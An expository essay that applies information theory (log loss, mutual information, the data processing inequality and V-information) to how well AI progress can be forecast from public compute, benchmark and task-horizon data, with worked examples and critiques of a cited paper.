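# How Much of AI Progress Can Be Forecast from Public Data

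## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting AI progress means predicting what AI systems, or the resources behind them, will look like at a later date. Forecasters outside the laboratories work mostly from public figures on how much computing power companies use to train their models, how those models score on published tests, and how the two have changed together so far. In principle, we can use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to calculate exactly how much someone who sees only these figures can know about AI in six months, two years or five years. To do this, we must clearly define the quantity to forecast and choose a rule for scoring forecasts.

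### The public measures of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on chips, electricity and time, so sales figures and building sites offer evidence of it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models going back to 1950. According to its *AI scaling* page, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Chip sales are only a rough guide to training compute, because companies also use the chips to serve customers.

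A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates compute to performance. In the best-known case, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports that a language model's error on unseen text falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of training data and in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. For example, if error = a × compute^(−b), with an illustrative b of 0.05, each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 11%. The formula doesn't include dates, so anyone who wants to forecast with it must first forecast compute, and then work out what a given error means for what a model can do.

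The error here is the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text, so a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this figure, also called log-perplexity, for OpenAI's models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the series covers 13 models and uses a fixed set of held-out data from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss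 was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and about 40% for GPT-4.

Pretraining loss is a limited measure of AI progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare.

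A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually between 0% and 100%. Scores are easy to read but hard to extrapolate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a score as an S-shaped curve, σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If α = 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 95% only to 98%. A benchmark that is far too hard or far too easy cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years or even months.

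The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way around this problem. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks together. Many models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks, which let the researchers estimate how difficult the benchmarks were relative to each other and place every model on one scale. By Epoch AI's count in June 2026, the current index draws on 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI's table of record scores lists GPT-5 at 150.00 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.55 in March 2026. A single number hides specialisation; Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, new results can also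 shift the scores of old models, so a model's score may change slightly between when a forecast is made and when it is settled.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve of the probability of success against human completion time. The agent's task horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and the agent usually works several times faster. GPT-5's success rate also varied among tasks of similar length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about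 a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The word "horizon" has a second meaning in forecasting. A *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A prediction made in January about December has a forecast horizon of eleven months, whether the predicted task horizon is one hour or one hundred hours.

Estimates of how fast task horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the task horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the measure on 228 tasks and 26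 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR was running out of tasks at the top of the range and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it added far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present that round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

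These series overlap. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the task horizon, and Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon. The two series together therefore provide much less than twice the information in one.

### Inputs, capabilities and events

"AI progress" can mean at least three sorts of target, and public data may say a lot about one and little about another.

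An input is something that goes into AI development, such as training compute or the number of chips in a data centre. Inputs take time to buy and build, and much of next year's supply is already on order.

A measured capability is a score, such as the record ECI as of December 2027 or the longest task horizon METR has measured. Forecasting it requires knowing the inputs and estimating what developers will achieve with them, which depends on research that nobody has done yet. The measure itself adds uncertainty, so a forecaster has to specify which version of an index or task suite will be used to score the forecast.

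An event is the crossing of a threshold by a date, for instance "some model has a task horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year". A modest disagreement about growth can become a large one about when an event will happen. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, which is eighteen months at two doublings a year and twelve months at three. How hard an event is to forecast also depends heavily on where the threshold lies. Almost anyone can correctly answer whether total AI computing capacity will be larger next year than this year, so a long run of correct answers to questions like that is very little evidence of forecasting skill.

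### Why a forecast should be a distribution

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest task horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the trend from 2019 through 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and its 80th percentile was about 40.

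The median alone, 24 hours, is almost certain to be wrong, and it doesn't show whether a result of 30 hours would be a near miss or a refutation. The full forecast also gives an 80% chance of a result above 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40. Someone who has to prepare for a 40-hour model can act on the second probability, and anyone can score both once the year is over.

### Log loss

The scoring rule used from here on is logarithmic loss, or log loss. The forecaster pays minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

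loss = −ln q(outcome)

The penalty is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats). Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to "above 15 hours". If that happens, the penalty is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats. If it doesn't, the forecaster gave only 20% to the actual outcome, and the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.609 nats, about seven times as much. A forecaster who gave 100% to the actual outcome would get no penalty, and one who gave it 0% would get an infinite penalty for ruling out what happened.

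Forecasters minimize their expected log loss by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. Under that belief, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats. Reporting 90% raises it to 0.765, because the loss is much larger when the event doesn't happen, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.693. In general, with a belief p and a report q, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

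A plausible scoring rule can fail the test by rewarding overconfidence. If the penalty were one minus the probability given to the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Log loss is not the only proper rule, but *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) uses it because it gives the value of information an exact meaning.

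A quantity such as a task horizon can take any value in a range, so its forecast uses a probability density instead of a probability. Two hypothetical forecasters might both give a median of 24 hours, with a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of the answer. The wide forecast has a standard deviation of 0.58, which roughly matches Cotra's percentiles, and the narrow forecast has half that.

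| Actual task horizon | Loss of the wide forecast (nats) | Loss of the narrow forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.37 | −0.32 |
| 40 hours | 0.76 | 1.23 |
| 80 hours | 2.53 | 8.30 |

A loss can be negative because a density can exceed one, and only the difference between two forecasts' losses is meaningful. The narrow forecaster scores 0.69 nats better than the wider one when the median is exactly right, and almost 6 nats worse when growth is much faster than expected.

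### Entropy, the information set and the baseline

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities, but not the outcome, still incurs some log loss when the outcome is uncertain. For a fair coin, the best forecast is 50% heads, and the loss is 0.693 nats on every toss. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the best forecast is 90%, and the average loss is 0.325 nats. This minimum average loss is called the entropy. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of each.

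A benchmark question can be scored the same way as the coin. An example is whether some model will pass 90% on a certain test by the end of next year. If half of a large family of such questions turn out yes, a forecaster who knows only that fact will give each one a 50% chance and have a loss of 0.693 nats on each. This forecast, made without looking at the data, is the baseline, which Catt calls the marginal predictor.

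The information set is everything that a forecaster may use on the date of the forecast. It excludes a figure that a company releases a month later, even if the company measured it before the forecast. For AI, it helps to distinguish a narrow public set from a wide one. The narrow set contains the published series on training compute, benchmark scores and scaling trends, while the wide set contains everything in print, including research papers, company statements, investment plans and construction permits. Both have gaps. For example, OpenAI's pretraining losses became public only in November 2026.

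Suppose the information set for the benchmark question is one fact, whether the best current model already scores above 70%. Suppose also that it does in half the cases, and that the answer turns out to be yes 80% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A forecaster who uses the fact perfectly gives a probability of 80% or 20% accordingly and has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats. This is the conditional entropy, the expected loss that remains after perfect use of the information set. Knowing the fact lowers the expected loss by 0.193 nats per question, which is the mutual information between the fact and the answer.

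The informed forecaster's loss is lower only on average. In one case out of five it is 1.609 nats, when the ignorant forecaster's would have been 0.693, so a single bad miss does not prove that the data were worthless or that the forecaster misused them.

The size of any saving also depends on the baseline, which is obvious for a coin but not for a series that keeps climbing. Suppose a forecast spreads its probability evenly over a ten-point band of the ECI, and the record lands in that band. The forecast saves ln 10, or 2.303 nats, against a baseline spread evenly over a hundred points. It saves only 0.693 nats against a baseline that assumes continued growth and covers twenty points.

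## Why mutual information is the largest possible improvement

In the benchmark example, one fact about the best current model lowered the expected loss by 0.193 nats. No forecaster could have expected a larger reduction from that fact alone. For any outcome and any information set, the mutual information between them is the largest improvement over the baseline that a forecaster can expect. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

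### The proof

Call the outcome Y and the information set I. Once the forecaster has seen the data, each possible outcome has a true conditional probability p, which the forecaster may not know, and a reported probability q. The expected log loss is −Σ p ln q, summed over the possible outcomes. Since ln q = ln p − ln(p/q), it has two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or D(p‖q) for short. It is the average extra loss of someone who reports q when the truth is p. Averaging both parts over everything the data might have shown gives

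expected log loss = H(Y|I) + E[D(p‖q)]

The conditional entropy H(Y|I) is irreducible because it doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. The average divergence is the approximation error, which better probabilities would reduce.

The divergence is never negative. For every positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x = 1. Setting x = q/p gives

−D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

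The last step holds because the sums cover only outcomes that can happen, so the true probabilities add up to 1 and the reported ones add up to at most 1. The divergence is therefore zero if q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise.

The baseline forecast has an expected loss of H(Y), so

gain over the baseline = H(Y) − H(Y|I) − E[D(p‖q)] = I(Y;I) − E[D(p‖q)]

I(Y;I) is the mutual information between the outcome Y and the information set I. The gain cannot exceed I(Y;I), and it reaches this maximum only if the forecaster always reports the true conditional probabilities. Catt calls this maximum the forecastability of the outcome.

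The proof holds however the forecaster arrives at q. The same limit applies to a trend line, a panel of experts and an AI system with unlimited computing time, which Catt calls "complexity futility". The proof assumes that the outcome and the data have a joint probability distribution. It also assumes that the forecaster has no other source of information, so an employee who has seen unreleased results may well beat a limit calculated for public data.

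### How much of the ceiling a forecaster reaches

Suppose four forecasters face yes/no questions with even odds. They all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and differ only in how much they trust it. Catt's exploitation ratio compares them by dividing the gain each one achieves by the largest possible gain.

| Probability given to the signalled answer | Expected log loss (nats) | Approximation error (nats) | Gain over the baseline (nats) | Exploitation ratio |
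|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.592 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 53% |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.193 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.640 | 0.140 | 0.053 | 27% |
| 99% | 0.929 | 0.429 | −0.236 | −122% |

All four forecasters favour the correct answer equally often. The cautious forecaster still gets more than half of the available gain, while the one who reports 99% would do better by ignoring the signal.

A forecaster can therefore have a disappointing record either because the data contain little information about the outcome, in which case only new data will help, or because the forecaster is using good data badly. The exploitation ratio would distinguish these cases, but calculating it requires estimating mutual information, which takes a lot of data. Catt considers the estimates most practical for series of at least 200 observations, with no more than three past values as inputs. Fithian's analysis of task horizons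 used data on only 26 AI systems. For most measures of AI progress, then, nobody can yet calculate a reliable exploitation ratio this way.

### Kelly's gambler and the history of the result

The result comes from a gambling problem in Kelly (1956), *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. A gambler has a private wire that carries the outcomes of baseball games between evenly matched teams while bets are still open at even odds, but the wire sometimes transmits the wrong outcome. Betting everything on every game maximizes expected capital, but the first error wipes it out. Kelly asked instead which bets make the capital grow fastest in the long run.

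If the wire is right 80% of the time, the answer is to bet 60% of the capital on each game. A win multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4, so the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats per game

This is exactly the mutual information between the wire and the result. Ten games with eight wins would multiply the capital by about 6.9. The approximation error corresponds to the growth a gambler loses by misjudging the wire's accuracy. A gambler who believes the wire is right 95% of the time will bet 90% of the capital, which will then grow by only 0.053 nats per game, the same as the gain in the table. A gambler who believes it is right 99% of the time will bet 98% and go broke.

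Climate scientists later used the same quantity to measure how predictable the climate is. *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability* (Kleeman, 2011), a review of the field, traces the idea in atmospheric and ocean science to a 1990 paper by Leung and North. In 2004, Timothy DelSole proposed mutual information as a measure of average predictability, and Catt credits him with showing that it equals the largest possible gain.

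*Predictability in a changing climate* (DelSole and Tippett, 2017) explains mutual information in a way that also makes sense outside climate science. It compares the forecast distribution, which uses current observations, with the climatological distribution, which doesn't. The divergence between them measures how far one set of observations moves the forecast, and its average over all possible observations is the mutual information. Data that never change the forecast contain no information about the outcome, so their mutual information with it is zero.

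Catt extended the identity from climate models to any outcome and any stated information set, one forecast horizon at a time. In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction*, Catt (2026) acknowledges that the "underlying identities are standard". This is reassuring for the question of AI progress, because the ceiling on forecast improvement rests on old and well-understood mathematics.

### Converting R² to nats

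Forecasters who use regression usually report R², the share of the outcome's variance that the data account for. If the outcome and the data are jointly normal (Gaussian), R² is enough to calculate the ceiling. A normal distribution with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²). Seeing the data reduces the variance to σ²(1 − R²), and when we subtract the two entropies, everything else cancels:

I(Y;I) = −½ ln(1 − R²)

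| R² | Standard deviation that remains | Ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 2.30 |

Raising R² from 0.9 to 0.99 improves a forecast as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9, because each step cuts the remaining variance to a tenth. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon. If the two measures were jointly normal, knowing a model's capability score would improve a prediction of its task horizon by 0.95 nats and cut the standard deviation of the log horizon to 39% of its original value. That improvement applies to models that already exist. For future models, a forecaster would also have to predict the capability score.

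Catt wrongly claims that the Gaussian value is a lower bound for every process with the same correlations over time. A series of yes/no outcomes that repeats its last value 80% of the time is a counterexample. Successive values have a correlation of 0.6, so R² is 0.36 and the Gaussian formula gives 0.223 nats. But the last value matches the next one 80% of the time, and it carries only 0.193 nats of information about it.

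Catt's argument relies on the fact that a normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. This limits how much uncertainty can remain after the forecaster sees the data, but it also limits how much there was before. The ceiling is the difference between the uncertainty before and after, and an outcome that isn't normal may have had less uncertainty to remove.

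*Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) corrected the same mistake in a 2004 paper that Grassberger co-wrote and Catt cites. In the counterexample, nearly all the observations are at a single point and the rest form a tight cluster elsewhere. The correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1, but if the cluster holds 1% of the observations, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats. Two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.99 would have 1.96 nats. Foster and Grassberger consider such extreme cases unlikely in practice unless the data have outliers.

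The lower bound is valid if either the outcome or the data are normally distributed, as Bowsher and Voliotis (2014) prove in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*. If neither is, a forecaster can transform the variables first, since stretching or squeezing a scale without changing the order of its values leaves the mutual information unchanged. The ceiling is therefore the same for a task horizon in hours as for its logarithm, although R² may be very different. Foster and Grassberger recommend replacing each value with its rank. A rank correlation of 0.87 then guarantees at least 0.66 nats of mutual information.

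A low correlation does not guarantee low mutual information. In data on gene activity, Foster and Grassberger found pairs of genes with a rank correlation below 0.1 and an estimated mutual information above 0.3 nats. These genes were strongly related, but far from linearly, apparently because the sample mixed two different populations of cells.

### Averages and baselines

A forecaster can easily beat the ceiling on a single question. When the 80% signal is right, a forecaster who gives its answer 80% probability gains 0.470 nats, more than twice the ceiling. Even over 25 independent questions, this ideal forecaster's average gain has a standard deviation of about 0.11 nats and exceeds the ceiling roughly half the time.

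Bad judgement can also look good through luck. Someone who reports 99% on ten such questions has about a one-in-nine chance of getting all ten right. If they do, their average gain will be 0.683 nats, three and a half times the ceiling, even though their method does worse than the baseline in the long run. A short run of successful AI forecasts is weak evidence of skill for the same reason.

The average can also hide large differences between dates. Suppose a disaster happens on one occasion in a thousand, and a warning system predicts it perfectly. The mutual information is only 0.008 nats per occasion, because on nearly every occasion the system confirms a baseline forecast that was already almost certain to be right. On the day of the disaster, however, the warning improves on the baseline by 6.9 nats.

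The ceiling also assumes that the baseline uses the correct overall frequencies. Suppose 80% of a family of questions resolve yes. Someone who knows only that will beat a coin flip by 0.193 nats per question, the same gain as from the 80% signal, even though the mutual information is zero. In general, if the baseline forecast is b and the true overall frequencies are m, the largest possible gain is I(Y;I) + D(m‖b).

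Kelly found this extra term in betting. If a bookmaker takes no cut but sets the wrong odds, a gambler who knows the true frequencies can make money without a wire, and the wire still adds its full mutual information. DelSole and Tippett found the same term in climate forecasting. Their standard measure does not count predicting that summer will be warmer than winter, since the baseline already includes the seasons. When the climate is changing, they add a second measure, the divergence between the new climatology and the old one.

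Predicting that AI compute and benchmark scores will keep rising is like predicting that summer will come. To measure how much a dataset improves a forecast, we should compare the forecast made with it to a baseline that includes what everyone knew without it.

### Goals other than log loss

The largest possible improvement equals the mutual information exactly only under log loss. As Bowsher and Voliotis note, the logarithmic score is the only smooth and proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. For jointly normal data, mutual information converts easily to squared error, because the largest possible percentage reduction in squared error is R². For most other goals, mutual information gives only an upper bound on the improvement.

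Fano's inequality applies to a forecaster who has to name a single answer from M possibilities. In nats, it is

error rate ≥ (H(Y|I) − ln 2) / ln M

Catt's version has 1 in place of ln 2, which is correct only when entropy is measured in bits. Suppose next year's record ECI is equally likely to fall in any of sixteen ranges, so that H(Y) is ln 16, or 2.773 nats, and the ceiling is 0.5 nats. Then H(Y|I) is 2.273 nats, and any forecaster will name the wrong range at least 57% of the time. The inequality is quite loose. With no information, it gives a minimum error rate of 75%, but someone guessing at random would be wrong 94% of the time.

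For yes/no questions, this short form is useless because its right-hand side is never above zero. A fuller version requires the entropy of the error rate to be at least H(Y|I). If H(Y|I) is 0.500 nats, the error rate must be at least 20%, which is exactly the error rate of someone who follows the 80% signal.

Pinsker's inequality limits how far the data can move a forecast on average. The distance is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. The average distance between the best informed forecast and the baseline is at most √(ceiling/2), with the ceiling in nats. For the 80% signal, the limit is 0.31. The actual distance is 0.30, since the signal moves the forecast from 50% to either 80% or 20%. If the ceiling were 0.02 nats, the data would change the probability of any given event by at most 10 percentage points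 on average.

Catt states this limit as if it applied to every forecast, but it applies only to the average. For the disaster warning, the limit is about 6 percentage points, but on the day of the disaster the warning raises the probability from 0.1% to 100%.

Pinsker's inequality also applies to practical decisions with bounded losses. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, better information can lower the expected loss by at most twice the average distance. A ceiling of 0.005 nats therefore limits the reduction to 0.10.

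Catt concludes that when forecastability is near zero, "no method under any loss can materially improve on the unconditional baseline". That is too strong, because a small fraction of an enormous cost can still be a lot of money. Suppose the disaster would cost $10 billion and $20 million of preparation would prevent it. Without a warning, doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million per occasion, so preparing every time isn't worthwhile. The warning provides 0.008 nats of information and reduces the expected cost to $20,000.

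## What the data processing inequality says about public data

The ceiling on a forecast depends on what the forecaster can see. Someone outside the laboratories sees only the public record, which is an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate account of what AI developers have built and plan to build. The data processing inequality is the standard theorem in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. It can therefore be used to compare the ceiling for the public record with the ceiling for the facts behind it.

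### The proof

Let Y be the outcome, such as next year's record ECI. Let S be the state of AI development on the forecast date, including unreleased models, experimental results and plans, and let P be the public record. Assume that P is related to Y only through S, so that someone who already knew S would learn nothing more about Y by reading P. In symbols, I(Y;P|S) = 0, where I(Y;P|S) is the conditional mutual information, the average amount of information about Y, in nats, that P adds to S.

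Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov chain and write it as Y → S → P. The arrows don't stand for causes, since next year's record can't cause this year's plans. Xie points out in *Lecture 4* of a Duke University course on information theory that a Markov chain is still a Markov chain when reversed.

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the information in two sources equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. We can start with either source:

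I(Y;S,P) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;P|S)

I(Y;S,P) = I(Y;P) + I(Y;S|P)

The last term of the first line is zero by assumption. Both lines have the same left-hand side, so

I(Y;S) = I(Y;P) + I(Y;S|P)

The last term can't be negative, because an extra fact never makes the best possible forecast worse on average. It follows that

I(Y;P) ≤ I(Y;S)

The two ceilings differ by exactly I(Y;S|P), the information about Y that the underlying facts would still add for someone who had read the whole public record.

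The ceilings are equal only when this difference is zero. If it is zero and P is a summary calculated from S, statisticians call P a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in S that bears on Y. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives the example of a coin that has one of two possible biases. The number of heads in a series of tosses contains as much information about the bias as the full sequence does, because the order of the heads is irrelevant. The world's total AI computing power would be a sufficient statistic for progress if only the total mattered, but not if it also mattered which company owns the chips.

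The same reasoning applies to anything a forecaster does with the public record. As Xie writes, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". A trend line fitted to P, for example, is a function of P, so it adds a link to the chain, and the ceiling for someone who sees only the trend line is no higher than the ceiling for P.

### A garbled signal

Take again the yes/no questions with even odds and a signal that is right 80% of the time, for which the ceiling is 0.193 nats. Suppose that only a laboratory sees the signal. The public sees a report of it, and a random error reverses the report 10% of the time. The report gives the correct answer when the signal is right and the report is faithful, or when the signal is wrong and the error happens to cancel it:

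0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Someone who reads only the report can gain at most 0.693 − 0.573 = 0.120 nats of information. Errors in a tenth of the reports have destroyed 38% of the original information, and no later analysis can restore it.

New data can restore some of the lost information. If a second report of the same signal has a 10% error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, the ceiling for the two reports together is 0.150 nats. Further independent reports would raise the ceiling toward 0.193 nats, but not above it.

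Missing reports do less damage than undetected errors, because forecasters can see which reports are missing and use the baseline for those questions. If every report is accurate but a random 10% are missing, the ceiling falls only to 0.173 nats. If a laboratory publishes the signal only when it is favourable, and everyone knows this, silence means that the signal was unfavourable, and no information is lost. In practice, laboratories stay silent for many reasons, so silence is usually weak evidence.

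Laboratories can also lose information by rounding. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how, in August 2026, Anthropic published a report that described AI's boost to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A fuller version that the company withheld from the public gave a best estimate slightly under two, with a higher true figure also plausible. Someone who read only the public sentence couldn't distinguish a factor of 1.4 from one of 1.97.

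The inequality compares averages, so outsiders can still outpredict insiders on some questions. In the garbled example, the laboratory gives 80% probability to the answer its signal indicates, and the public gives 74% to the answer in the report. The signal is wrong on one question in five, and on those questions the public gets the better score. A few such cases are therefore not evidence against the inequality.

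### The argument about AI

AI laboratories know more than they publish, and outside forecasters work from what is public. The ceiling for forecasts from public data is therefore no higher than the ceiling for forecasts from public and private data together.

Good evidence supports the first premise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other nonpublic data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). As older examples, Buck Shlegeris recalls in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept the reasoning model o1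 secret for ten months.

The value of this private knowledge is less clear. Shlegeris, who works on AI safety outside the big laboratories, guesses that a job inside one would be about as informative as seeing all the semi-public information about AI 2.5 months early. The median answer from laboratory staff whom Shlegeris asked was similar. If the same were true of forecasting, an insider predicting twelve months ahead would have roughly the same ceiling as an outsider predicting nine and a half months ahead, which is a modest advantage. However, Shlegeris was judging what would help to make AI go well, not what would lower a log loss. The estimate also compares an insider with a well-connected researcher who hears industry gossip, so the gap is probably larger for someone with only public data.

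Shlegeris is also a counterexample to the second premise. Researchers at the laboratories sometimes tell him things that look like leaks of important secrets. A forecaster who hears such things has more information than the public record contains, so the public ceiling doesn't apply. The premise holds only for forecasters who rely only on public data.

S in the proof is the state of the whole field, which no single laboratory knows, so it does not follow that every laboratory can forecast AI progress better than every outsider. Shlegeris notes that employees have to wait for news of their competitors, much as outsiders do, and that a company may not show its own staff everything. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

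An example adapted from Tulsiani shows that a laboratory's knowledge of its own plans can be useless for a forecast that also depends on another laboratory. Two laboratories each toss a fair coin to decide whether to release their next model in spring or in autumn, and a forecaster must predict whether they will choose the same season. Knowing one laboratory's choice gives no information about the answer, so the forecast stays at 50%. Knowing both choices gives 0.693 nats, which is enough to be certain. An outsider who heard reliable rumours from both laboratories would therefore know the answer when neither laboratory did. If the first laboratory then announced its season, the public forecast would still be 50%, but the second laboratory would know the answer.

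The safe comparison is therefore between the public record and the public record combined with private data. If L is any collection of private data, the chain rule gives

I(Y;P,L) = I(Y;P) + I(Y;L|P) ≥ I(Y;P)

This holds whether or not the data form a Markov chain, which is useful because publication can affect Y in ways that a company's private files don't reveal. For example, competitors may adopt a method that the company publishes. Anthropic was worried about this and told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

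The conclusion is true but weak, because it ranks the two ceilings without giving a value for either. For jointly normal data, suppose that public and private data together have an R² of 0.95, which gives a ceiling of 1.50 nats. If public data alone have an R² of 0.94, their ceiling is 1.41 nats, and secrecy hardly matters. If public data alone have an R² of 0.10, their ceiling is 0.05 nats, and outsiders can predict very little. The inequality holds in both cases, so anyone who claims that AI progress is unpredictable from public data needs other evidence about the size of the gap.

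### Why computation seems to create information

The main objection to the inequality is that it seems to contradict experience. People who work with data routinely process them, and their predictions improve.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent version of the objection. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. It started from the rules and a learning algorithm, both short. By the usual measures, its final network contains almost no information beyond what was in the rules and the algorithm, a conclusion that Finzi and colleagues think "is clearly missing the mark". Mathematicians likewise derive new knowledge from axioms without new observations.

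*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a measure that takes this into account. The paper's opening example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

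The measure is called V-information. V is the set of forecasting rules that a particular forecaster is able to use. Each rule turns the data X into a probability distribution for Y, and V must also allow the forecaster to ignore the data. The definition has three parts:

- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any rule in V can achieve with the data.
- H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss that any rule in V can achieve without the data.
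- I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is the V-information.

If V contains every possible rule, V-information is the same as mutual information. If V contains only what ordinary language software can do, the encrypted messages have close to zero V-information, but the decrypted text may have a lot. Decryption raises the usable information without changing the mutual information.

For a simpler case, suppose the two laboratories both announce their seasons, so public data now implies the answer to the question. A forecaster who uses a basic logistic regression, which adds up the separate effects of the two announcements, will still say 50% every time, because neither announcement has any effect on its own. If someone adds a column to the spreadsheet that records whether the two seasons match, the same regression can get every answer right. The new column raises the V-information from zero to 0.693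 nats, even though it is computed entirely from the other two.

Xu and colleagues overstate the conflict when they describe such cases as "invalidating the famous data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure and gives the better interpretation, which is that a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The inequality applies to the best of all possible rules, while V-information describes the best rule available to a particular forecaster. Both can be correct, because a forecaster limited to fewer rules can't do better than one who may use them all, so H_V(Y|X) can never be lower than the conditional entropy H(Y|X).

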